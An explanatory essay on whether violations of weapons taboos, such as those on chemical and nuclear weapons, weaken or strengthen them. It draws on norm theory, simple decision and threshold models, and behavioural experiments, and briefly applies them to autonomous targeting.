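# Do violations weaken or strengthen weapons taboos, and what follows for autonomous targeting?

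## Weapons taboos, violations and how to measure a norm's strength

Most weapons are lawful, and governments argue only about when and how armies may use them, but for a few kinds they argue about whether anyone may use them at all. Poison gas, nuclear weapons, anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter small explosives over a wide area) are so widely condemned that a state using them risks its reputation. Treaties ban some of these weapons for the states that have joined, while restraint on others depends more on shared expectations than on law. Most prohibitions of this kind are eventually violated, and scholars disagree about whether violations weaken or strengthen them.

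Writers disagree about whether violations have weakened or strengthened the taboo on chemical weapons. After the sarin attack of August 2013 on Ghouta, near the Syrian capital, the political scientist Richard Price argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, since both sides denied using gas, other governments protested, and Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Other writers soon saw the taboo weakening. RAND's *A Norm in Crisis* (2018) followed a chlorine attack that reportedly killed more than 40 people in the Syrian town of Douma. A day later Young (2018), in *Has the Use of Chemical Weapons Become A New Norm*, put that question to a panel of specialists. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) gave Russia's use of Novichok nerve agents against dissidents as its most serious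 example. But Price (2019), in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, found no overall trend of erosion.

Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from different ideas of what a norm is and what would count as weakening it.

### Norm, law, taboo and stigma

A norm here means a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. Lesch and Marxsen (2023), in *Norm Contestation in the Law Against War*, point out that international relations scholars treat the ban on anti-personnel mines as a norm and the United States as a challenger to it. The United States is not legally bound by the ban, because it never joined the treaty banning the mines and no customary rule prohibits them. If it laid these mines, it would therefore violate the norm without breaching a legal ban.

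A legal norm is one that states have formalised through recognised sources, mainly treaties and custom, which is settled practice that states accept as obligatory. Lawyers ask whether a rule binds a particular state at a particular time. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only after Ghouta, so the attack did not breach that treaty, although older rules against gas warfare, in the 1925 Geneva Protocol and in customary law, were already in force. A rule can also be in force without influencing anyone's behaviour. Stimmer's *The Politics of International Norms* separates rules from norms because some rules lack the "normative pull" that makes others expect a state to follow them.

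A weapons taboo is a norm so strong that people condemn any use of the weapon outright instead of weighing each case. The standard example is the taboo on using nuclear weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It* quotes the political scientist Nina Tannenwald's definition of a taboo as "a particularly forceful kind of normative prohibition". Some American decision-makers once thought it plausible to use small nuclear weapons on the battlefield in a limited war, but Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* describes such options as now "practically unthinkable". A taboo in the full sense keeps planners from considering an option at all, whereas an ordinary norm only makes the option less attractive.

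Stigma is the disgrace that attaches to a weapon and to whoever uses it. Sauer and Reveraert (2019) borrow the idea from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who defined stigma as "an attribute that is deeply discrediting". *A convention beyond the Convention*, written while states were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, argues that weapons treaties set standards well beyond their signatories, largely by stigmatising the weapon. A government that hasn't joined such a treaty doesn't break it by using the weapon, but may still be embarrassed by photographs of that use. How much the embarrassment matters depends on the government. Adler-Nissen argues in *Stigma Management in International Relations* that stigmatised states actively respond to stigma in their own ways, so it can't be assumed to make them comply.

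### Why a broken norm can still be valid

A norm concerns what ought to happen, so a single violation cannot refute it the way a contrary event would refute a prediction. Price's reading of Syria relies on this argument, which Price credits to a 1986 article by Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie: a norm can remain valid despite a violation, and the evidence of whether it does is how the violator justifies the act and how others respond.

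The prohibition on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter has had the longest test of this kind. In 1970 the lawyer Thomas Franck published "Who Killed Article 2(4)?", and Lesch and Marxsen recount that other scholars have declared the rule dead again after later major breaches. Russia, which is bound by the rule as a UN member, broke it by invading Ukraine in 2022. The International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its operations, and 141 states voted in the General Assembly to condemn the invasion. Lesch and Marxsen observe that without a valid prohibition, there would have been no normative means for that pushback. They also note that the 52 states that did not support the resolution hold more than half of the world's population. The vote can therefore be read as condemnation by nearly three quarters of the UN's members or by governments representing a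 minority of humanity.

Validity is states' acceptance that a norm obliges them, and compliance is whether they act on it. The two can diverge for a while, but not indefinitely. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that constant non-compliance destroys a norm over time, because states stop trusting that the others feel bound. On their account, a norm is stable while states still describe breaches as breaches and a "comparatively high" level of compliance persists. The level required differs from norm to norm, and they offer no number, so two careful observers could disagree about whether the same record shows a stable norm.

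Counting violations is not enough to measure a norm's strength, because non-use has many causes. States can refrain from using a weapon because they fear retaliation or lack useful targets, even when the norm has little influence on them. Most accounts of the Second World War credit Allied leaders with restraint over gas, but E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* cites the historian Ulf Schmidt's finding that Allied forces came very close to launching chemical warfare. Counting breaches also gives the same weight to a secret use that the perpetrator lies about for years and an open one that a defence minister announces with pride. Lesch and Marxsen warn more generally against confusing what is normal with what is required.

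Government statements alone are no better a guide to a norm's strength than behaviour, because governments lie. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann conclude that neither is a complete measure by itself.

### Four measures of strength

A norm's strength is how far states accept it, obey it, and defend it when someone breaks it. Scholars usually call this robustness and have not agreed on one way to assess it. In *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, Lesch and Zimmermann (2025) report that assessments vary widely and have often produced competing conclusions, depending on the concepts and theories behind them. Some scholars look at a norm's legal character and the institutions around it, others at compliance and implementation, and others at "concordance", meaning how widely states endorse the norm in treaties and public statements. Many combine these approaches.

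One influential way to combine measures of a norm's strength is a 2019 scheme by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann. Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026), in *Norms*, summarise it as four indicators: concordance, third-party reactions to violations, compliance, and implementation. Price's 2019 article on Syria used a similar scheme. For weapons, it helps to assess the violator's own statements separately from general concordance, because a state that denies using a weapon sends a quite different message from one that defends using it. The measures below include this change.

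| Measure | Evidence to look for | Suggests a strong norm | Suggests a weak norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Uses, stockpiles, preparations | Use stays rare even where it would help militarily | Several states use the weapon, repeatedly |
| What violators say | Denials, excuses, open defences | The violator denies the act or pleads an exception | The violator rejects the prohibition itself |
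| How third parties react | Statements, votes, sanctions, force | Many states respond, friends of the violator among them | Silence, or protest from the violator's enemies alone |
| Law and military doctrine | Treaties, membership, manuals, training | States join treaties and write the ban into orders | States withdraw or plan for use |

Each of these measures is imperfect. Third-party reactions are especially important because no court has final authority over every state. Stimmer quotes the British diplomat Jeremy Greenstock telling the inquiry into the 2003 Iraq war that international law has "no Supreme Court", so whether an act counts as a violation depends in part on who objects to it. But objecting takes little effort, and a hundred press releases may matter less than one cancelled arms contract. *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (2019) argues for considering the views of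 non-state actors and ordinary publics as well as governments. That is reasonable, though the public does not decide when to order strikes.

The measures can also conflict, as in this invented case. A treaty bans a type of incendiary shell, and for thirty years no member fires one. Then one member, Norland, fires a dozen in a border war. It denies everything and blames its enemy. Ninety governments condemn the attack, but Norland's two largest trading partners keep quiet and nobody imposes sanctions. Within a year, three more states join the treaty, and a neighbour rewrites its artillery manual to permit the shells in retaliation.

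Compliance has slipped slightly, with one breach in three decades. Norland's denial looks like a sign that the norm is strong, because Norland is conceding that the shells are shameful. The reaction has been broad but has required no sacrifice from anyone. The fourth measure is mixed, because law has tightened while doctrine has loosened. Researchers will therefore report a stronger norm if they count treaty members and a weaker one if they read artillery manuals. The manual probably deserves more weight than the denial, because an army that trains to retaliate has changed what it is likely to do in the next war, whereas Norland gave up very little by lying.

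### Erosion, reinforcement or no effect

Lesch and Zimmermann sort theories of why norms gain and lose strength into five groups: power and coercion, socialisation and stigmatisation, contestation and crisis, precedent and deviance, and institutionalisation and legalisation. For weapons, theories based on power emphasise whether a strong state will punish the violator, while those based on precedent emphasise whether other armies treat the first use as permission. Theories based on institutions give more weight to inspectors and treaty bodies than to either.

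The empirical findings do not settle the question. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn compared six security cases and found, according to Dal Mastio and Panizza, that the outcome depended on how strong a norm's challengers were relative to its defenders, and on how precise and institutionalised the norm was. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann gave the challengers' power less weight. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later book by Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, partly reconciles the two views. Relative power mattered in its historical cases, while in its contemporary cases norms weakened where states thought international institutions were procedurally unfair.

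These theories rest on two rival claims about what a violation does. According to the erosion hypothesis, a violation weakens the norm. In the years after a well-publicised breach, more states should use the weapon or prepare to, violators should hide less and defend themselves more openly, the next comparable breach should draw a milder response, and treaties or manuals should loosen. The hypothesis fails wherever a breach was widely known and none of this followed. Some scholars hold a version that is very hard to test. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann cite Ryder McKeown's view that a norm loses some salience merely because someone challenges it in public, even if its defenders restore most of it. Unless that loss shows up in one of the four measures above, no evidence could count against this view.

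The reinforcement hypothesis is that the response to a violation leaves the norm stronger than before. If so, use of the weapon should become rarer, the next violator should face harsher consequences, and states should join treaties or tighten doctrine because of the breach. The hypothesis fails where a loud outcry is followed by more frequent use or a weaker response next time. Its supporters do not usually claim that the effect is automatic. In an article on the Syrian case published by The American Legion (2013), it depends on someone upholding the norm, "lest the violations become routine".

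To show that a violation strengthened a norm, evidence must show a change from before the violation to after it. Denial and condemnation are easily mistaken for such evidence, but they show only that the norm still mattered when the violation happened. Of the evidence Price offered in 2013, Syria's entry into the Convention is the clearest example of a change.

A violation may also change nothing. Other states may treat it as the act of an outcast and behave as before, or they may be restrained mainly by something the violation doesn't affect, such as the weapon's limited military value. This possibility deserves more attention than it usually gets, because authors who argue against erosion often end up with evidence that violations have no effect. Price's 2019 conclusion that the trend does not indicate erosion is weaker than the 2013 claim, and it fits an unchanged norm about as well as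 a stronger one.

Whether a norm appears stronger or weaker after a violation also depends on when it is assessed. Good Authority judged that the 2013 agreement to dismantle Syria's arsenal bolstered the norm, and then noted that reports of chlorine bombs began to surface in 2014. An observer who stopped in December 2013 would have concluded that the norm had been reinforced.

### Autonomous weapons and the word "violation"

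An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. For example, an operator might send a drone to patrol a stretch of road and strike any armoured vehicle its sensors recognise. The operator chooses the road and the kind of target, and the drone selects the particular vehicle and when to strike. In a target-recommendation system, by contrast, software proposes targets and people decide whether to attack them. The distinction is clear in principle but can blur in practice, because the officer who formally makes each decision may glance at the proposal for only a few seconds before approving it.

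A rule on autonomous weapons would protect what is usually called human control, meaning some degree of human judgement over the use of force. Governments disagree about how much judgement to require. A strict rule might require a person to approve every target, while a looser one might require only that a commander understand the weapon and limit where, against what and for how long it operates.

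"Early use" describes the use of autonomous weapon systems better than "violation" does, because no treaty specifically prohibits them. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties, where decisions need consensus. A strike by such a weapon may break the general law of war, for instance by hitting civilians indiscriminately, but so may a strike with a rifle or a howitzer. Whether the general rules already restrict the autonomy itself is a separate legal question. Apart from these legal questions, using such a weapon can at most go against an expectation that is still forming and that some governments do not share.

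Both hypotheses need adjusting where no prohibition exists, because an early use has no prohibition to erode. It can make the practice ordinary before governments agree on a rule, shock them into writing one, or have no effect. Compliance cannot be measured without a rule to comply with. The other three measures still work, but they have to be interpreted slightly differently. For example, a government that conceals an act no specific rule forbids may expect disapproval, which would be evidence of an emerging norm, or it may only be keeping a military secret.

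Silence from third parties changes its meaning most. After a chemical attack, it suggests that an established norm is decaying, whereas with autonomous weapons it may be part of how a permissive norm forms. In a 2018 article summarised by Dal Mastio and Panizza, Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that standards for these weapons can emerge from how armed forces develop, test and deploy them, without public debate or legal text, and that such standards can contradict commitments that states consider fundamental.

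## How one violation changes what others do

Suppose that Norland, the invented state that fired a dozen banned incendiary shells, has several neighbours with similar shells in storage. The attack can make them more likely to use their own. One neighbour may imitate Norland because its generals had not thought of the shells as a usable weapon and now they do. The country that Norland attacked may retaliate in kind and become a second violator. A third government may notice that Norland has kept its trade and its embassies, and conclude that the penalty for breaking the norm is smaller than it had assumed.

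The same attack can also make the neighbours more careful. News of it reminds officers and diplomats of a ban they had not thought about for years. Governments that publicly condemn Norland find it awkward to fire such shells later. The outcry may lead to new enforcement, such as a laboratory that can trace the shells or a law that imposes sanctions on the next offender.

Several of these effects usually operate at once, so what matters is which of them are larger in a given case.

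### The costs a violator expects

A simple decision rule shows how the effects interact. A state complies with the norm if

g < p × C + q × R

where g is its military gain from using the weapon, p is the chance that others will identify it as the attacker, C is the cost of the condemnation that follows (including any sanctions), q is the chance that the enemy will retaliate in kind, and R is the cost of that retaliation. The numbers below are an illustration, not an estimate of any real government's calculation. The gain is 10 in every row.

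| Situation | p | C | q | R | Expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any breach | 0.5 | 16 | 0.2 | 20 | 12 | Comply |
| Another state's breach goes unpunished | 0.5 | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 9 | Violate |
| Investigators then become better at identifying attackers | 0.8 | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | 12 | Comply |
| Investigators are as good, but condemnation costs little | 0.8 | 3 | 0.2 | 20 | 6.4 | Violate |
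| The enemy has no such weapon | 0.5 | 16 | 0 | 20 | 8 | Violate |

One unpunished violation lowers C from 16 to 10, which is enough to change the choice. An effective investigation raises p from 0.5 to 0.8 and changes it back. But p is multiplied by C, so better identification achieves little once condemnation is weak. The same increase in p adds 4.8 to the expected cost when C is 16 but only 0.9 when C is 3.

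The last row describes a government fighting rebels who cannot retaliate with the same weapon, so only condemnation can restrain the government. If it has a 50% chance of being identified, C would have to exceed 20.

Retaliation in kind works differently from the other effects. Once the enemy is firing the shells, a state suffers from them even if it holds back, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. The expected penalty for using the weapon falls from 12 to 8. A single breach can therefore end restraint between two enemies even if the rest of the world condemns it as strongly as before.

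The rule describes a government that is already weighing the weapon's advantages. Under a full taboo, planners don't weigh those advantages at all, and a breach may do most of its damage by prompting them to start. The rule also leaves out any reluctance that doesn't depend on punishment or retaliation.

### When one breach spreads and when it stops

Whether one violation leads to many depends on how the gains and losses from a violation differ from state to state. The sociologist Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, worked out the logic for riots. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.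 If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join in.

If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, the share at the next moment is r(t+1) = F[r(t)], where F(x) is the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

The decision rule gives each state a threshold of this kind. Suppose each new violator reduces the harm from condemnation by 2 points, so that with p at 0.5 the expected loss from violating falls from 12 to 11, then to 10, and so on. Five states would gain 12.5, 11.5, 10.5, 9.5 and 8.5 from using the shells. The first state violates immediately, which lowers the expected loss to 11 and leads the second to violate, and so on until all five have used the shells. If the second state's gain were 10.5 instead of 11.5, only the first state would use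 them, because no other state would gain more than 11. With the original gains, the violations would also stop after the first state if governments punished it hard enough to keep the expected loss at 12.

Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what a group does. The two crowds in the square are almost identical, yet a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob of radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. An isolated use of a banned weapon can be misread in the same way. In the version where no other state follows the first violator, the other four may look committed to the norm, even though one more violation by any of them would lead the rest to follow.

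That second violation might come from an accident or a disobedient commander. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome depend less on exactly who is in the group. One unpredictable actor can keep the behaviour spreading when it would otherwise have stopped.

The model gives all participants equal influence, which is a serious simplification for weapons. A breach by a major power presumably makes it much easier for others to follow than a breach by a state that is already an outcast. Granovetter also took people's preferences as given, whereas the reinforcement hypothesis is largely a claim that condemnation changes them.

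### Experiments on litter and theft

Psychologists have tested what people do after seeing someone break a norm, though their experiments involved litter and small sums of money, not weapons. They distinguish the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what most people approve of. A violation can affect both, because it adds an example of the forbidden conduct and may also remind onlookers that others disapprove of it.

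In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) observed 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital parking garage that the researchers had either cleaned or covered with litter. On the way, some people saw a stranger drop a handbill, while others passed a stranger who dropped nothing. Everyone then found a handbill on their own windscreen, with no bin nearby. In the littered garage, 54% of those who had seen someone litter threw their handbill on the ground, compared with 32% of those who had not. In the clean garage, those who had seen someone litter were less likely to do so themselves (6% compared with 14%).

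The researchers proposed that the falling handbill drew attention to the floor, which showed what people usually did there. The difference between the two garages was statistically significant, but neither change was significant by itself. A larger experiment gave clearer support. Among 484 residents of a women's dormitory who found a flier in their mailbox, 10.7% littered when the floor was clean, 3.6% when it held one conspicuous piece of watermelon rind, and 26.7% when rubbish covered it.

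The watermelon rind finding, that a single piece of litter discourages more littering, is the least secure part of the research. It is therefore a weak basis for predicting the effect of a lone breach of a well-kept weapons norm. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *A focus theory of normative conduct*, summarises a 2021 attempt by Bergquist and colleagues to repeat the experiments. They again found less littering in clean places than in littered ones, but their results for the single piece of litter contradicted the original. Cialdini and Jacobson (2021), in *The role of perceptual and decisional narrowing in replicating*, replied that the new results fit poorly with much other research on norms. Until someone settles the dispute, the experiments support the claim that many visible breaches encourage more, but only weakly support the claim that one visible breach discourages them.

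Cialdini and colleagues also found evidence about disapproval, partly by accident. On a windy day the litter in the garage blew against a wall and looked swept up. Almost nobody littered, even after seeing the stranger drop a handbill. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 127 visitors, leaving the litter scattered for some and sweeping it into piles for others. Among people who saw the handbill fall, 45% littered when the rubbish was scattered and 18% when it was in piles. There was plenty of litter in both cases, but the piles showed that somebody objected to it.

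Other studies disagree about how easily disapproval has this effect. *The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* reports experiments in which drawing people's attention to disapproval reduced littering in both clean and littered places. Dear-Ferguson (2025) showed online participants pictures of clean and littered places and found that adding an anti-littering sign did not change how they perceived the norm. That study measured perceptions and intentions, not actual littering, so the two findings aren't directly comparable. Still, a foreign ministry's statement of regret is probably more like putting up a sign, while a severe sanction is more like cleaning up the litter.

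Breaking one norm can also weaken others. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, ran six field experiments in the Dutch city of Groningen. In an alley where people parked bicycles and a sign forbade graffiti, 33% of cyclists littered when the walls were clean and 69% when graffiti covered them. At a car park, the researchers put up a fence with one notice against locking bicycles to it and another against walking through a gap. 27% of people used the gap when four bicycles stood unlocked near the fence, and 82% did when the bicycles were locked to it. Keizer and colleagues argue that signs of bad behaviour weaken people's concern to act properly and leave them more influenced by convenience or greed, so the effect goes beyond imitation.

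For their most striking result, they left an envelope with a visible five-euro note hanging out of a mailbox. When the surroundings were clean, 13% of passers-by stole it, compared with 27% when there was graffiti on the mailbox and 25% when there was litter around it. This result is also their weakest statistically. The litter comparison is between about nine thefts among 71 people in clean surroundings and 18 among 72 with litter, and its chi-squared value of 3.545 is below the 3.84 needed for significance in a conventional two-sided test.

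Most of these settings contained several violations, such as a wall covered in graffiti or four abandoned shopping trolleys. That is closer to a norm that many people have already broken than to a norm that was recently broken once. If the effect carries over to war, armies would be more likely to use gas in a conflict where they already shell hospitals and starve towns than in one where they otherwise obey the law.

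### What happens when hidden violations become known

Unlike people who litter, violators of weapons norms can often hide what they did. In 1968 the sociologist Heinrich Popitz argued that norms survive partly because most violations stay hidden. *Beliefs about Lying and Spreading of Dishonesty* (Rauhut, 2013) explains Popitz's reasoning that people usually underestimate how often others break a rule, which helps keep them obedient. If they learned the true rate, they would see breaking the rule as more normal and do it more often. Rauhut's example is the Kinsey report on sexual behaviour, whose publication changed both conduct and norms.

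*Lifting the veil of ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, 2015) tested the idea with 466 people who threw a die in private and were paid according to the number they reported. Nobody could identify individual liars, but the researchers could estimate how much a group lied from the distribution of reported numbers. Participants who had learned about other people's lies lied more on their next throw than those who had not.

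The experiment separates imitation from the discovery that violators go unpunished. In the decision rule, p was zero throughout, so learning about other people's lies could not have lowered anyone's fear of punishment. People evidently have some reluctance to lie that doesn't depend on punishment, and it weakens when they learn that others are lying.

To find out what happens to people who expect too much dishonesty, Rauhut then had 240 participants throw dice in groups of ten. Some of them estimated what the others were reporting before learning the true figures. On average, the information raised lying only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant, but the effect went in opposite directions depending on what people had expected. Among people who had underestimated the others' lying, an estimated 25.6% lied with the information and 12.7% without it. Among people who had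 overestimated it, an estimated 21.8% lied with the information and 56.3% without it.

These gaps may exaggerate the effect of the information. Rauhut sorted participants into the two groups again in each round, after the feedback had begun, so informed and uninformed members of a group may have differed in other ways too. But the pattern makes sense, and it qualifies Popitz's argument. Exposing violations should weaken a norm when people had thought almost everyone obeyed it, and strengthen it when they had thought everyone was cheating.

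Governments could underestimate or overestimate how many others violate a weapons taboo. A government that believed nobody used nerve agents would learn from an exposed attack that the norm is weaker than it thought. One that suspected all its rivals of keeping secret stockpiles might learn from inspectors that most do not. An investigation raises the chance of identifying the next violator, but it also tells everyone that a violation has occurred. If no punishment follows, that news could encourage more violations than the risk of being identified deters. Rauhut notes that disclosure often brings tougher sanctions and greater stigma, as it did when the public learned of child abuse by Catholic priests, and in such cases it need not lead to more violations.

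It also matters whose example people see. In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) let 842 students give money to a charity or take money from it in each of 20 rounds. The student and the charity each began every round with 100 tokens, worth ten dollars. In a separate survey, students judged taking the money inappropriate, but more than two-fifths of participants took some in the first round. Students who could see the choices of others in their group took an average of 21.9 tokens more in later rounds than in the first. Those who could not see one another's choices took 4.9 more, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

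The increase came from copying bad examples and ignoring good ones. For every token that others took, a student gave about a quarter of a token less, while other people's generosity had no reliable effect. A third group of students also saw whether the others had given the same answer as they had to a question about Philadelphia's baseball team. These students followed good examples as well as bad ones, and took only 7.5 tokens more than in the first round. Bicchieri and colleagues conclude that even a trivial sense of similarity can protect a norm without punishment, but acknowledge that they did not test whether showing people any extra information would have had the same effect.

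If governments behave as the students did, a violation by an outcast is more harmful than it looks, because the students copied bad examples even from people with whom they had no evident bond. The experiment also suggests that visible compliance by allies and partners could counteract a breach, whereas compliance by strangers does not.

### From people to states

Someone holding a flier in a parking garage decides alone, within seconds, and with almost nothing at stake. Governments consult lawyers and generals, have enemies who may retaliate, and number fewer than 200, so the percentages from these experiments can't simply be applied to them. The history of the laws of war is a more direct test.

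The political scientist James Morrow summarised that history in a draft chapter for a New York University law seminar, IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009). In twentieth-century wars, states generally followed the treaties on chemical weapons and generally failed to keep limits on targeting civilians, while rules on prisoners of war worked in some cases but not others. Armies broke all of these rules at some point. If imitation alone determined how states responded to violations, the rules on gas should have failed as the rules on civilians did.

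Morrow argues that a law of war has to be self-enforcing. The parties are already fighting, so neither can appeal to a higher authority to punish the other, and each will keep to a limit only if that is its best response to what it expects the enemy to do. A treaty helps by making clear what both sides should expect.

*Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009) treats this as a game between pairs of opposing soldiers, who each honour or violate a rule. If both honour it, each gets 0, and if both violate it, each gets −1. If only one violates it, the soldier who honours it gets V, a negative number, and the violator gets T, the temptation, minus a personal loss from committing an atrocity, which varies between soldiers from 0 to 1.

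The same payoffs can lead to very different rates of violation. With T at 0.1 and V at −1.2, values chosen here only for illustration, Morrow's formulas give three stable patterns of mutual expectations, in which 13%, 77% and 100% of soldiers violate the rule. In the third, even soldiers who would prefer mutual restraint violate it to protect themselves.

Morrow concludes that strategic expectations, not reciprocity, drive behaviour in this game, since no soldier suffers later retaliation for a violation. The model does not describe how an army moves from one pattern to another. But if soldiers respond to the level of violations they last saw, any level below 77% moves towards 13%, and any level above 77% rises until everyone violates the rule. A few violations would then do no lasting damage, but a wave of them could destroy the rule, much as in Granovetter's crowd.

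Gas may be a special case. Morrow suggests that soldiers might rather hold back and occasionally be gassed than fight a war in which both armies use gas constantly. In the game, V would then be greater than −1. If V is −0.8 and T is still 0.1, total breakdown is no longer an equilibrium, and when both sides behave alike only about 8% of soldiers violate the rule. This would help explain why restraint over gas survived breaches while restraint over prisoners sometimes collapsed. It would also mean that restraint over gas was due partly to the unpleasantness of mutual gas warfare and not only to the norm.

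Governments have further reasons to violate a rule, and these change during a war, so the gain g in the decision rule changes too. In Morrow's model of two states fighting a series of battles, violations become more attractive when they bring a larger battlefield advantage, when the violator loses less by them, and when the violator is closer to winning. A government that complied for years may therefore break the norm when victory seems near, even though its view of the norm and the likely punishment have not changed.

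## How violators deny, excuse or defend what they did

The penalty for a violation depends partly on what the violator says about it. If investigators accuse Norland of firing banned shells, its foreign ministry can deny that it fired them. It can also admit firing them and argue either that the ban has an exception, perhaps for shells aimed at an empty forest, or that the ban is outdated. In the decision rule, a denial lowers p, the chance that others identify the attacker, while the other two replies aim to lower C, the harm their condemnation does to the attacker.

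How a government responds to an accusation also affects the norm. A government that denies the violation concedes the ban, one that pleads an exception tries to narrow it, and only one that openly defends the violation rejects it. Governments sometimes change their response as evidence accumulates. Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, give the example of Iran, whose military shot down a civilian airliner in January 2020. Officials first cited a mechanical fault, then admitted "human error" in a crisis they blamed on American "adventurism".

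The value of a verbal concession depends on what happens in practice. Petersohn argues in *The Anti-mercenary norm and the Market for Combat Force* that the trade in private combat services has grown since 2013 even though nobody has revised the norm against mercenaries. After a violation, both violators and compliers have an interest in maintaining the appearance of compliance.

### Challenges to application and to validity

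Some scholars treat any public challenge to a norm as damaging, while others think norms need argument. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, quote Wiener's earlier claim that "only a contested norm can ever be a good norm". Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that the effect of a challenge on a norm depends on what the dispute is about.

A state that challenges a norm's application accepts the norm but disputes whether it covers a particular case, or what it requires there. Such disputes are unavoidable because drafters can't foresee every situation, and settling them makes the norm more precise and helps states learn what it requires. A state that challenges a norm's validity questions whether states should expect this conduct of one another at all. As more states doubt the norm's validity, they stop describing breaches as breaches, and compliance eventually falls.

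Disputes over how a norm applies become dangerous when they turn into disputes over whether the norm is valid, or when they never end. If they never end, nobody can say what the norm requires, so nobody can recognise a violation. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes over application where a norm is abstract and demands action than where it is precise and only forbids something. Most weapons bans are precise prohibitions, so a steady run of claimed exceptions to one of them should be more worrying than the same number of disputes about a vague duty.

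Orchard and Wiener's example of a norm that survived repeated disputes is the responsibility to protect, which governments adopted by consensus at a United Nations summit in 2005. It obliges each state to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and obliges other states to step in if that state fails badly. In 2008, after a cyclone hit Myanmar and the military government refused foreign help, the French foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, proposed invoking the norm. Other governments rejected the idea, which made it clearer that the norm doesn't generally cover natural disasters. A challenge to how a norm applies need not be a pretext. Kouchner may well have been sincere, since Orchard and Wiener cite research showing that French policy had taken a broad view of human protection since the 1980s.

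Deitelhoff and Zimmermann concluded in 2013 that hardly anyone disputed the core of the responsibility to protect, and that arguments over Libya and Syria concerned only its application. That reading was generous, because states can accept a norm in principle and still almost never find a case to which it applies. A decade later, Orchard and Wiener still described the 2011 intervention in Libya as the only time the Security Council had authorised force for humanitarian reasons without the consent of the state concerned.

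Whaling is an example of the more damaging pattern. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling with exemptions for aboriginal communities and scientific research. Commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade. The early disputes were about the exemptions; Japan, for example, worked hard to argue that its research whaling was legal.

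During the 1990s the argument shifted to the whaling ban itself. Its supporters had presented it as temporary while scientists worked out how many whales were left, but they kept it in place after scientists declared some populations out of danger. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and Iceland in 2006. Several Caribbean and African states, most with little interest in whaling, rejected the ban as outside interference with their use of natural resources. In 2006 the pro-whaling states passed a resolution against the ban, but they lacked the three-quarters majority needed to lift it.

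Deitelhoff and Zimmermann blame the shift partly on the ban's defenders. American threats of sanctions and campaigners' attacks on whaling ships provoked a backlash that made whaling a matter of principle, though the industry had little economic value. The commission also had no body that could rule on disputed cases. Enforcement can make violations less attractive, but if its targets think it unfair, it can also push them from claiming exceptions to attacking the norm.

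When they wrote, the ban on commercial whaling had lost acceptance, but whaling had not surged. Norway and Iceland together caught 516 minke whales in 2012. In 2019 Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling. This fits their prediction that compliance declines after a norm loses acceptance, but one country's departure does not show a widespread decline.

### Do challenges to validity cause the decline?

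The 2023 book *International Norm Disputes* tested the theory on more cases. Zimmermann and colleagues compared four contemporary norms (the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect, the whaling moratorium and the duty to prosecute that underlies the International Criminal Court) with two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers disputed the validity of the norms' core claims. They stayed strong when challengers disputed only how to apply them and the disputes did not become permanent.

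None of the six cases is a ban on a weapon, and comparing cases cannot fully settle whether the challenge to a norm or its decline came first. Governments may attack a norm openly because support for it has already collapsed, in which case a challenge to its validity is partly a symptom of decline. Similarly, Morse and Pratt argue that a direct attack on a law is most feasible when its audience is only weakly committed to it.

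Another explanation puts more weight on unpunished violations. *Why Some Norms Disappear?* (Panke and Petersohn, 2012), as Deitelhoff and Zimmermann summarize it, argues that non-compliance starts to erode a norm when nobody punishes it, and that the norm is gone once people no longer regard the new practice as non-compliance. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann object that the case studies never examine this last step.

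*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn 2016) argues that when challengers are stronger than defenders, a precise norm dies if its wider setting is changing, because nobody can reinterpret it to fit. A vague norm in a stable setting survives with a narrower scope. Precise weapons bans therefore leave less room for a compromise that would keep a powerful challenger inside the rule, although they make violations easier to recognise.

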